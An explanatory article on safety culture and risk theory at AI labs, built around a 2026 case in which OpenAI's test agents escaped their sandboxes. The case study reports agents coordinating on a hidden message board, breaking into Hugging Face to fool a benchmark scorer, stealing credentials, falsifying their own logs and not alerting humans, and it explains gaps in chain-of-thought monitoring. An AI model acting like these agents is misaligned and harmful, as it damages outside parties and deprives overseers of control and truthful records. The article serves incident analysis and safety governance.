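# Safety culture and control frameworks for unforeseen catastrophic events at AI labs

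## Safety culture, control frameworks and unforeseen events defined

Safety culture is the shared priorities and habits that decide how an organisation treats danger when nobody is checking. An advisory group of nuclear experts introduced the term in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, and airlines, hospitals and oil companies later adopted it. The same concern now applies to frontier AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI models. Their staff test and run systems whose abilities they do not fully know in advance, so some of the accidents they face will have no written procedure. Whether such an accident stays small depends partly on people who notice it and speak up, and partly on the lab's control framework, meaning its standing rules, roles, thresholds and procedures for keeping risk within bounds.

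### Culture, climate and the written framework

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) introduced the term "safety culture" in its review of Chernobyl and used it again in 1988, both times without defining it precisely. INSAG advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists usually cite as INSAG-4, defined the term as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear plant safety gets the attention it deserves, ahead of everything else. A 2016 version of the definition, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, no longer mentions nuclear plants and refers to protection and safety in general.

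INSAG divided safety culture into the framework of policies, duties, training and audits that management supplies and the way staff respond to it. The group insisted that good procedures are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. Because it expected every organisation to answer "But this is what we do already", it added questions that an outsider could put to a plant. One is whether staff stop and think when they face an unforeseen situation.

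It helps to distinguish safety culture from the control framework, although INSAG put both under one name. A framework can set out decision rights, meaning who may halt a training run and on whose advice. The best-known examples in AI are frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie a lab's safeguards to its models' dangerous capabilities. No framework can include instructions for a log entry that nobody foresaw, so an engineer has to notice for herself that the entry is odd and think it worth someone's time.

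In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the British psychologist James Reason (1997) called the IAEA definition "something of a 'motherhood' statement", true but of little use because it describes an ideal without a means of reaching it. He thought managers could build a safety culture out of ordinary practices, since practices are easier to change than adults' values. He illustrated the stakes by comparing airlines. In 1995, a passenger's risk of being on a flight with a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst carriers to 1 in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42, although airlines everywhere fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. Reason attributed most of the gap to safety culture, while acknowledging that national and company resources play a part. The figures alone cannot establish that culture was the main cause, because they don't measure it.

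Safety climate is a narrower term than safety culture. It means what staff say in a survey about how seriously their organisation takes safety, and it is the measurable surface of the culture. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter by a committee advising the US aviation regulator, explains the difference using the organisational theorist Edgar Schein's three levels. The top level is visible things such as rewards and dress codes, the second is stated values, and the bottom is shared assumptions so familiar that staff can hardly put them into words. The committee warned that surveys represent culture only "at a surface level and at a specific moment in time". For example, a lab's staff might all say in a survey that they can raise a concern, while every team takes it for granted that launch dates do not move.

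### How organisations handle bad news

Reason himself described an "informed culture", in which the people who manage and operate a system have current knowledge of the factors that determine its safety. He considered this a safety culture in most important respects and divided it into four parts.

In a reporting culture, people report their own errors and near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, an engineer at an AI lab who left a test model connected to the internet overnight would report it the next morning, even though nothing happened. She will do so only if she trusts how the lab handles blame, which is why Reason added a just culture, in which the lab punishes reckless acts but not honest mistakes. The lab would thank the engineer for her report, but discipline a colleague who switched off monitoring to meet a deadline. Reason rejected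 a blanket amnesty, which he thought staff would find neither credible nor fair.

In a flexible culture, control passes during an emergency to whoever there knows most, then returns to the hierarchy afterwards. For example, the on-call engineer can stop a run at three in the morning without first calling a vice-president. Finally, a lab with a learning culture is able to draw the right conclusions from reports and willing to act on them. After the overnight mistake, such a lab would change the network settings for every team's test environment, not just hers.

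In a typology the sociologist Ron Westrum first set out in 1988, staff learn what their leaders care about and pass information on accordingly. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model behaves better when it appears to recognise a test. In a pathological organisation, where leaders care most about personal power, her manager tells her to drop the finding from the launch presentation. In a bureaucratic one, where departments guard their territory, she files a ticket with the team that owns the test. That team repairs the test, but the people training the next model never hear about the finding. In a generative one, where leaders care most about the mission, she tells the training team that day by whatever channel is quickest, and somebody checks the other tests for the same flaw.

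Westrum also ranked organisations' responses to a sign of trouble: suppressing it, isolating the person who reported it, explaining it away in public, fixing the one instance, fixing every instance, and inquiring into the cause. Many case studies fit his scheme. Systematic tests are scarcer, and some of those in hospitals found no link between type of culture and patient outcomes. The scheme is more useful for describing how a unit handles bad news than for predicting accidents.

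### Black swans, and who is surprised

Engineers were already using the term "unknown unknowns" in the 1950s (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016), but the popular name for an event that nobody saw coming is "black swan", from Nassim Taleb. His 2007 book defines a black swan as an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact, and is explained afterwards as if it could have been predicted.

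The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven made the idea more usable for organisations by asking whose expectations count. For Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, a black swan is an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge and beliefs. He distinguished three kinds:

- events unknown to everyone, such as a new type of virus;
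- events that the analysts did not know about or consider, but that other people knew;
- events that the analysts did consider, and set aside because they judged the probability negligible.

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven was a main contributor, illustrates the difference with a man who drinks daily from a water container and one day swallows poison. If the analysts had never heard of the poison but other specialists had, the analysts failed to consult them. If the analysts had listed the poison and then ruled it out with a physical argument, the argument was wrong. Rare events with good statistics, such as extreme waves, do not count as black swans in this scheme, because engineers can calculate their frequency and build for them.

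Some risk specialists find the usage too loose. Ale, Hartford and Slater observe in *Dragons, black swans and decisions* that "black swan", Taleb's term for a complete surprise to everybody, has spread to events that surprise only some people. The wider sense is more useful to an organisation, which can do something about a surprise that its own employees, or somebody else's, could have prevented. For a lab, an unforeseen event is therefore a severe event that its own risk analysis had left out or dismissed.

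OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows that a company's leaders may not know what some of its staff know. In July, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June, on-call responders traced suspicious network activity to agents using such a board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 and 6 July, while the company was repairing damage from further agent activity, the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's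 systems within a week.

Coordination between agents was thus a black swan to the leaders, though the engineer on call already knew about it. Reporting it to the leaders would have removed their surprise but might not have prevented the break-in, since the responders who knew about the board had let the run continue. Sharing what only some people know makes an event foreseen, but someone still has to judge it serious.

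### Why a list of named risks falls short

Most organisations manage risk by listing hazards, estimating a probability and a consequence for each, and assigning safeguards to the worst. Under this method, Aven's three kinds of event go without safeguards for different reasons. Nobody can list an event that is unknown to everyone. An event known only to outsiders is missing unless the analysts happen to consult the right people. A dismissed event may well have been listed, but with an estimated probability so low that no one acted on it.

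A probability estimate calls for caution because it depends on what the analysts know and assume. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association writes it as P(A|K), the probability of event A given background knowledge K, where K includes every assumption the analysts made. Two risks can have the same probability even though one estimate rests on decades of data and the other on a guess, and a table of probabilities does not show this difference. Until about 1960, for instance, engineers accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments seemed to confirm this, but they had used too little gas. Larger trials showed that every hydrocarbon gas can explode in the open. An AI lab that tests a model for an hour and then lets it work for a week relies on similarly limited evidence.

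Events are harder to foresee when they result from a combination of conditions. Any drilling company would obviously list a blowout, the uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well, as a hazard. But the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* disaster required the combination of a misread pressure test, unnoticed fluid entering the well, a diverter that could not handle the gas and a cutting valve that failed to seal. Twenty conditions that are each harmless alone can form 4,845 combinations of four, more than any analyst will write scenarios for.

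Repetition also raises the chance of at least one rare event. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening at one oil installation in a year has about a 1 in 100 chance of happening across 100 installations. If a lab ran 10,000 independent tests in a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious escape, it would have a 63% chance of at least one. The list is still useful, because hazards that people can name need specific safeguards. The association concludes that probabilities are the wrong tool for black swans, and that organisations also need to be alert to signals and resilient, meaning able to absorb a shock from a source nobody had thought of.

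The association considered events unknown to everyone fairly unlikely in the oil industry, which has strong knowledge and long experience. AI labs have neither advantage, because their main source of hazard, the model, changes several times a year and even specialists predict its abilities badly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

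Some forecasts were far off. In 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but it did so less than two years after the survey.

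Todd chose which forecasts to score. They covered test results, revenue and similar measures, and none concerned the kind of accident a lab would have. Some forecasts also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario of very rapid progress, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But underestimates are more dangerous for people designing safeguards, because the ability arrives before the protection against it. More than one company reported surprises. In the weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models, too, had hacked real-world systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

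### What kinds of evidence exist

Evidence about which culture or framework works best has to be indirect, because counting AI catastrophes cannot settle the question. Even if ten labs ran for five years without one, the yearly risk per lab could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Most of the indirect evidence comes from older industries.

Accident theories offer plausible mechanisms and help researchers decide where to look, but those mechanisms may be rare or weak in practice. Researchers who spend months aboard an aircraft carrier or in a control room can describe how people there catch errors, but cannot prove that those habits produced the good safety record. Accident investigators can use documents and sworn testimony to reconstruct who knew what and when. Their findings are prone to selection bias, because they start out knowing the outcome and seldom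 examine organisations that behaved the same way but had no accident.

Staff surveys cover many workplaces and can show whether safety climate and injuries are correlated, but not which causes which. Trials that compare groups with and without a safety programme can test causation, but only for outcomes common enough to count, such as attitudes, reports or minor injuries. Simulator experiments come closest to an unforeseen event, because researchers can give many crews the same surprise and vary one thing at a time, although the crews know that nobody will die. For AI labs, the evidence so far consists of published policies, legal duties, incident reports and staff accounts. Policies and laws show what a lab has promised or must do, while incident reports and staff accounts give some view of what it did, in the few cases that became public.

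## A case at an AI lab: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is unusually well documented for an accident at an AI lab. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August 2026, and three outside researchers published their own the same day. Readers can use the two reports to follow a warning sign through the company, from the first sighting to the halt 54 days later. But the outside researchers studied only what the agents did, so nearly everything public about what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI.

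### How a test became a break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program to reach a hidden code. The company had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. It relied on isolation for protection, running each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer with no direct access to the internet or to other agents.

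The agents did share one service, an internal store of software packages, and turned it into a message board. Many of them were stuck. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right code for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the code on the first evening.

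Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised the agents were its own, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

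### Signals and responses

| Date (2026) | Signal | OpenAI's response | Days before the 19 July alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approx.) | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and disallowed internet access | None that reached the leaders who handled the July outage | 54 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network activity; responders trace it to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 22 |
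| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator control of the package store | Staff take the store offline, rebuild it and revoke the agents' credentials | 14 |
| 7 July | None | Cyber tests resume | 12 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face; no alarm reaches OpenAI's staff | None | 8 to 6 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | On 17 July OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | 3 |
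| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual account activity | Responders begin stopping the tests | 0 |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials in OpenAI's files match those taken from Hugging Face | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym entirely | – |
| 21 July | None | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | – |

OpenAI had 46 days between the first sighting and the start of the break-in. Fourteen days before the break-in, the on-call staff let the test continue, and four days before it, the company restarted its cyber tests. The earliest runs that the outside researchers saw after the restart began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet about three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July.

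OpenAI moved fairly quickly once it looked in the right place. It made the link to Hugging Face a day after the 19 July alert and told the public a day after that. It took the first steps to stop the tests five and a half hours after the alert, which came at 12:03 UTC. That would be a respectable response time against a human intruder, but in those hours the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own cloud storage and created a new administrator account.

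### Who knew, and who could have stopped the test

OpenAI has not named the team that saw the message board in May, or said whom the team told or whether it could have halted the run. The agents were in training at the time, and nothing had broken. No specific rule seems to have covered what the team saw. OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but it began adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended) only after the break-in. The company concedes that such behaviour takes forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". For example, a note from one agent to another involved no attack by an outsider and no harmful answer to a customer.

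The responders of 27 June understood the agents' activity better than anyone else did before the break-in, since they knew that agents were using the package store both to exchange messages and to reach further into the network. Nothing published explains why they advised letting the test go on, but several reasons are plausible. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so signs of hacking may have looked like the test working as designed. The responders also seem not to have known that agents had gained administrator control of the store the evening before, because OpenAI reports finding evidence of that only on 5 July. OpenAI describes cheating by agents as a common problem in training, and staff who see it often may gradually stop treating it as a warning, which is known as normalisation of deviance. It is unclear who made the final decision, since the responders only "advised".

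On 5 July the company's ordinary security process took over and, by its own standards, worked. Staff took the store offline the same day, preserved its contents, closed the route the agents had used and told the vendor about the flaw. These steps repaired the software but did not address the agents' conduct. In Westrum's ranking of responses to trouble, this counts as fixing the one instance. The rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect, but some of the agents that ran after the restart came from a model that had been in training while the old board existed, and they soon found another way to leave messages.

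Restarting the tests was a separate decision that needed its own conditions. OpenAI has not said who at the company approved the restart or on what evidence. The conditions appear to have been that the known flaw was closed and the service was running. A stricter condition would have been an explanation of why agents had attacked the store. Anyone who asked for that explanation would have had reason to go back to the responders of 27 June.

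Nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening. The company had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests, which had the fewest restrictions. OpenAI had a reason to switch off the filters that block hacking, since they would have hidden the models' full ability. That reason did not apply to the monitors, which can read a model's reasoning without interfering with its work.

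The alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from a cybersecurity monitoring tool, and both times responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. They let the tests run in June and stopped them in July, so at least one of the missed chances resulted from responders' judgement rather than a failure of detection. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter OpenAI account published the same day, says they "should have".

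### The response and the new rules

In the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut 311 parts of the package store that agents had used for messages. By 23 July the company had closed down all known work with the research model's family and locked the weights, the files that contain a trained model, but on 29 July it found one more version running. It had meanwhile stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the findings, and a board committee oversaw the review.

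The longer-term change is a protocol for misaligned behaviour, to be part of the existing incident plan. It has four elements, and each answers a gap in the events of May to July:

- Severity triggers say which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level calls for. OpenAI's examples include unauthorised coordination between agents, which is what the internal team saw in May.
- An escalation procedure covers both automatic alerts and things that employees notice for themselves.
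- Cross-functional ownership names the teams that must take part. Security staff handled the July outage without knowing what another team had seen, and the protocol is meant to bring safety and security people into the same response.
- Decision rights settle who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart.

The most concrete rule applies to the most severe alerts, which page responders at any hour. The responders may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the alert was real. If this rule had been in force and the alert had counted as severe enough, OpenAI would have expected them to pause the test.

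This is an improvement, because a tired engineer now has to justify continuing an expensive run rather than stopping it. But several parts were still plans in August, when OpenAI was "developing" the severity framework and "working on" a system that automatically ends a test when nobody answers the page. The company has not published how often the alerts are false. If false alerts frequently stop expensive work, staff will come under pressure to loosen the rule. The published outline also doesn't cover what an employee should do if she disagrees with the responder on call.

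OpenAI wrote the triggers after learning what its agents could do, so, like any list of named risks, they may also miss the next strange behaviour. If they do, much would depend on whether the 30-minute rule applies to employees' reports as well as to automated alerts.

### What OpenAI's monitoring estimate is worth

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

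The estimate is credible for this incident. The agents were remarkably open in their reasoning. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). A monitor that reads such sentences has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong, and no monitor was reading them before the incident.

The estimate is much weaker evidence about the next incident. OpenAI acknowledges that it used the hindsight of its investigation to make the monitors better at recognising these particular behaviours, and it then tested them on the same incident. The estimate also comes without a false-alarm rate, and a monitor that raised an alarm every hour would have caught the break-in too. A more informative test would use incidents that played no part in the tuning and would count the false alarms in ordinary weeks.

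People at OpenAI had already seen part of the problem 46, 14 and 6 days before the break-in, so more than a day's warning is also modest by comparison. An extra alert around 10 July would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, so the estimate applies to the monitors and the 30-minute rule together.

### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether frontier models could cause catastrophes, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for the analysis.

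OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions about the models and the test, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the training runs in May and the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the final text, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers stated that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it.

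Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part. None alerted a human, and the researchers' search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to reach anyone, though they didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the other agents on the board instead. Giving agents a simple way to page a person would take little effort, but this evidence suggests that few would have used it.

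The inquiry also shows how much findings depend on access to records. The researchers began their first visit with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by the second, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They reported the gap, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a nearly complete set. They discovered only then that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsified parts they found were small tests. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the public would probably not have learned about the falsification from it.

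The main weakness of the analysis is that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the transcript reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than the three researchers could read themselves. They caught the model making errors, expected that they had missed others, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked samples by hand, and the broad counts are more reliable than the accounts of individual events.

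A footnote describes a different kind of pressure. METR relies on good relations with the labs, and the researchers wrote that they were aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They said this affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. Few investigators are so candid, though readers can't tell how the report would have differed without that worry.

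### The case for an independent investigator

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credited OpenAI with inviting respected researchers but objected that the company under investigation had chosen its investigators and decided what they saw. Others had already asked the US government to investigate. MacKenzie, in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, reported that a coalition of AI policy and safety groups wrote to the Trump administration at the end of July. According to MeriTalk, the groups asked for an inquiry, with independent auditors, into how the breach occurred and whether safeguards and reporting had been adequate. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, called on Congress to investigate in an open letter.

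Arnold and Llerena want a permanent federal body for serious AI incidents, Common Dreams reported. It would have its own experts and resources, and it could compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that Congress has charged with investigating civil aviation accidents. The NTSB issues recommendations and leaves regulation to others. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already recommended an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents.

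The gaps in the record are a good argument for such a body. An investigator with the power to compel testimony could ask the people who responded on 27 June why they let the test run, ask the team that saw the board in May whom it told, and find out who approved the restart. The three outside researchers could not do any of this under their terms.

Companies' early accounts of their own accidents also tend to be incomplete. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity and that the models had been looking for test solutions. It did not mention the message board or the earlier alerts. The board became public on 5 August, in a talk at a security conference, and the alert of 27 June became public only with the August report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out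 that even then OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. These omissions need not have been in bad faith, since the company was still investigating. But an outside body would at least not have to wait for the company to decide what was relevant.

Time is one of the serious practical objections. METR, which has proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported. Labs release new models in less time than that. METR suggests quicker, narrower first reports, which would help establish the basic facts but not the causes.

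Expertise and equipment are also scarce. The three researchers needed OpenAI's transcripts, its staff's explanations and its computing power. A public agency would have to buy or borrow these, and would compete with the labs for the same few specialists. METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved. After this incident, OpenAI encrypted the research model and withdrew it from use. This was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented the outside researchers from querying the model or reproducing its behaviour. An agency would need a secure place to run such a model, and would then be holding a dangerous model itself.

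An agency would also have difficulty deciding what to investigate. An aircraft crash is public, but a lab can have a serious near miss that nobody outside it can detect. METR's May 2026 survey of four companies listed 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. An agency could not investigate all of them in depth, and it would not hear of most unless labs had to report them. The Hugging Face case became public because the agents attacked a company that noticed the attack and disclosed it.

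Compulsory investigations might also make staff more guarded. US law has partly solved this problem in aviation by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, and an AI agency would need similar protection. Jackson and Ford concede that government control has pitfalls, and that nobody yet agrees on what outside monitoring should look like or how to enforce it. These objections bear on the agency's design and caseload, but they are weaker as a defence of the present arrangement, which excluded the most important questions about OpenAI's own decisions from the inquiry from the start. Even without a new law, a lab could agree in advance to let outsiders set the scope of the next inquiry and interview the responders.

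### How much weight one case can bear

OpenAI did not stop a test after its own staff had seen agents breaking out of their limits, and the news did not reach the people in charge within a few weeks. Before July 2026 someone might have argued that neither failure would happen at a leading lab, and one case is enough to disprove such a general claim. The detailed sequence of decisions in this case is also useful to anyone who writes procedures for another lab.

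This case cannot show how common such failures are, or that OpenAI handles warnings worse than its competitors do. Nobody has published a comparable record of a lab that saw the same signs and stopped in time, partly because such an event would leave little to write about. The case also cannot show that the new protocol would have worked, since the protocol has not yet been tested by a surprise of this size.

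Even the decision of 27 June to let the test run is hard to judge fairly without knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI's responders deal with. If they see hundreds a year and nearly all are harmless, the decision was an understandable mistake, and the remedy is a better way to sort alerts. If they see only a handful, it was a poor decision on the evidence they had. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the number.

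## Whether complex organisations can avoid disaster: theory and field studies

Better management might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, or an accident like it might have been bound to happen eventually. Sociologists have debated similar questions about complex organisations since the 1980s. Charles Perrow of Yale University argued that some technologies will produce disasters however hard people try to avoid them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, then conducted field studies of a few organisations that had run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents.

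### Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable

Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His argument has five steps:

1. Parts of any large system fail. Designers make mistakes, operators slip and suppliers send faulty components.
2. Some systems have high interactive complexity, which means that small failures can combine in ways that no designer expected and no operator can make out at the time. Each failure may be trivial, and may even have a backup.
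3. Some systems also have tight coupling, so that one failure spreads to the next part faster than people can step in.
4. These two properties demand opposite forms of management. In a complex system, the people nearest the trouble need freedom to investigate and improvise, since headquarters cannot know what is going on. In a tightly coupled one there is no time for that, and everyone has to carry out a rehearsed response on orders from the centre. An organisation cannot do both at once.
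5. More safeguards may not help, because every added device brings new connections and so new ways to fail.

Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will occasionally have accidents that nobody could have prevented. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. As Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains, he distinguished them from ordinary breakdowns because the designers had not anticipated how the failures would interact. He recommended dividing systems into modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. He thought society should abandon nuclear power plants because they could not be divided this way and an accident could be catastrophic.

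The theory of normal accidents covers fewer disasters than its reputation might lead readers to expect. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserved the term "normal accident" for accidents in which everyone tries very hard to be safe. He therefore excluded Chernobyl, Fukushima, Bhopal and the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout, and blamed all four on management. The company operating Fukushima eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. In 1984 Perrow had expected a major nuclear accident within ten years. The Chernobyl accident happened two years later, but by his own definition it is not evidence that some accidents are inevitable. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has doubted that even Three Mile Island was a normal accident.

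Since Perrow gave no frequency for normal accidents, counting disasters can hardly prove him wrong either. His first three steps are most useful as advice about where to look for trouble. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the fifth goes too far. They agree that backups can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they point out that engineers can also make a system safer by simplifying it or by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. A ship's designers can provide lifeboats without knowing every way the ship might sink. Dulac and colleagues are a little unfair in writing that Perrow considered only backups,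 since he also recommended modules, but they are right that making a system safer need not make it more complex.

### Where an AI cluster falls on Perrow's two axes

A computing cluster that trains or tests frontier models has high interactive complexity. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, so they cannot list in advance how it will use the services around it. Perrow's test is whether the designers anticipated the interaction, and OpenAI's designers evidently did not expect agents to use a package store as a message board.

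Coupling is harder to classify because it depends on what the cluster is doing. A large training run is tightly coupled, since thousands of chips work in step and one faulty machine can halt them all, but the usual result is lost time, and engineers restart the run from a saved copy. Tests of agents are more worrying. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet within hours of the July restart, and people who have to notice, discuss and escalate a problem will often be too slow to respond in that time.

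A lab can, however, stop a test with almost no danger. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat for days after shutdown and must be cooled throughout, whereas a halted program does nothing further. A lab can also loosen the coupling by giving each test its own copy of shared services, or passwords that expire when the test ends. An AI cluster is therefore highly complex, but tightly coupled mainly where its owner has chosen speed and convenience over slack. This puts it in a better position than Perrow's nuclear plants, although that position worsens once a model's actions affect anything outside the lab or customers depend on the model hour by hour.

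The break-in at Hugging Face was not a normal accident by Perrow's strict standard. OpenAI's staff had seen warnings and let the test run, so the case resembles the management failures that Perrow distinguished from normal accidents, in which complexity and coupling made the accident worse but did not cause it.

### What the Berkeley researchers saw

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began work at Berkeley in the mid-1980s to explain high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer disasters than the number of opportunities would suggest. The group chose its cases for their good records. It studied the US air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and the aircraft carriers *Enterprise* and *Carl Vinson*, and later added the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

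In *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, Bourrier (2011) pieced together how the team worked at sea. Three senior researchers followed the two ships for three years and joined them for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned in the tower how to launch and recover aircraft. When the pace allowed, they typed up their notes every few hours. They soon found formal interviews and questionnaires of little value. Roberts explained in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that this was because a researcher has to know roughly what is going on before she can write a good question. The group published little else about its methods, which makes the work hard for others to repeat.

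Aircraft carriers have a steep formal hierarchy, and Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) often saw the salutes and orders they expected, but flight operations ran differently. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* reports that even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck had a duty to suspend flights immediately if he saw danger, without asking anyone. Superiors might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they would not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right. Officers from different units settled the next day's flying by argument and turned to a superior only in rare deadlocks.

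The best-documented practice concerns the arresting gear, the cables that stop an aircraft as it lands. Crews had to set four separate engines for the weight and speed of each arriving plane. If the setting was too heavy, the gear could tear out the plane's tailhook, and if it was too light, the plane could roll off the deck into the sea. As many as a dozen people around the ship listened while crews called out and repeated the settings. Experienced listeners paid more attention to departures from the usual pattern than to the words themselves.

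By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had logged 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that cost an aircraft. Veterans recalled perhaps six or seven serious errors across the whole US fleet in twenty years. From this the researchers estimated that about one setting in a million contains an uncorrected error with serious consequences. The estimate relies on memory, and nobody recorded the errors that crews caught in time. It also covers only one task. Dulac and colleagues note that carrier landings as a whole have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities.

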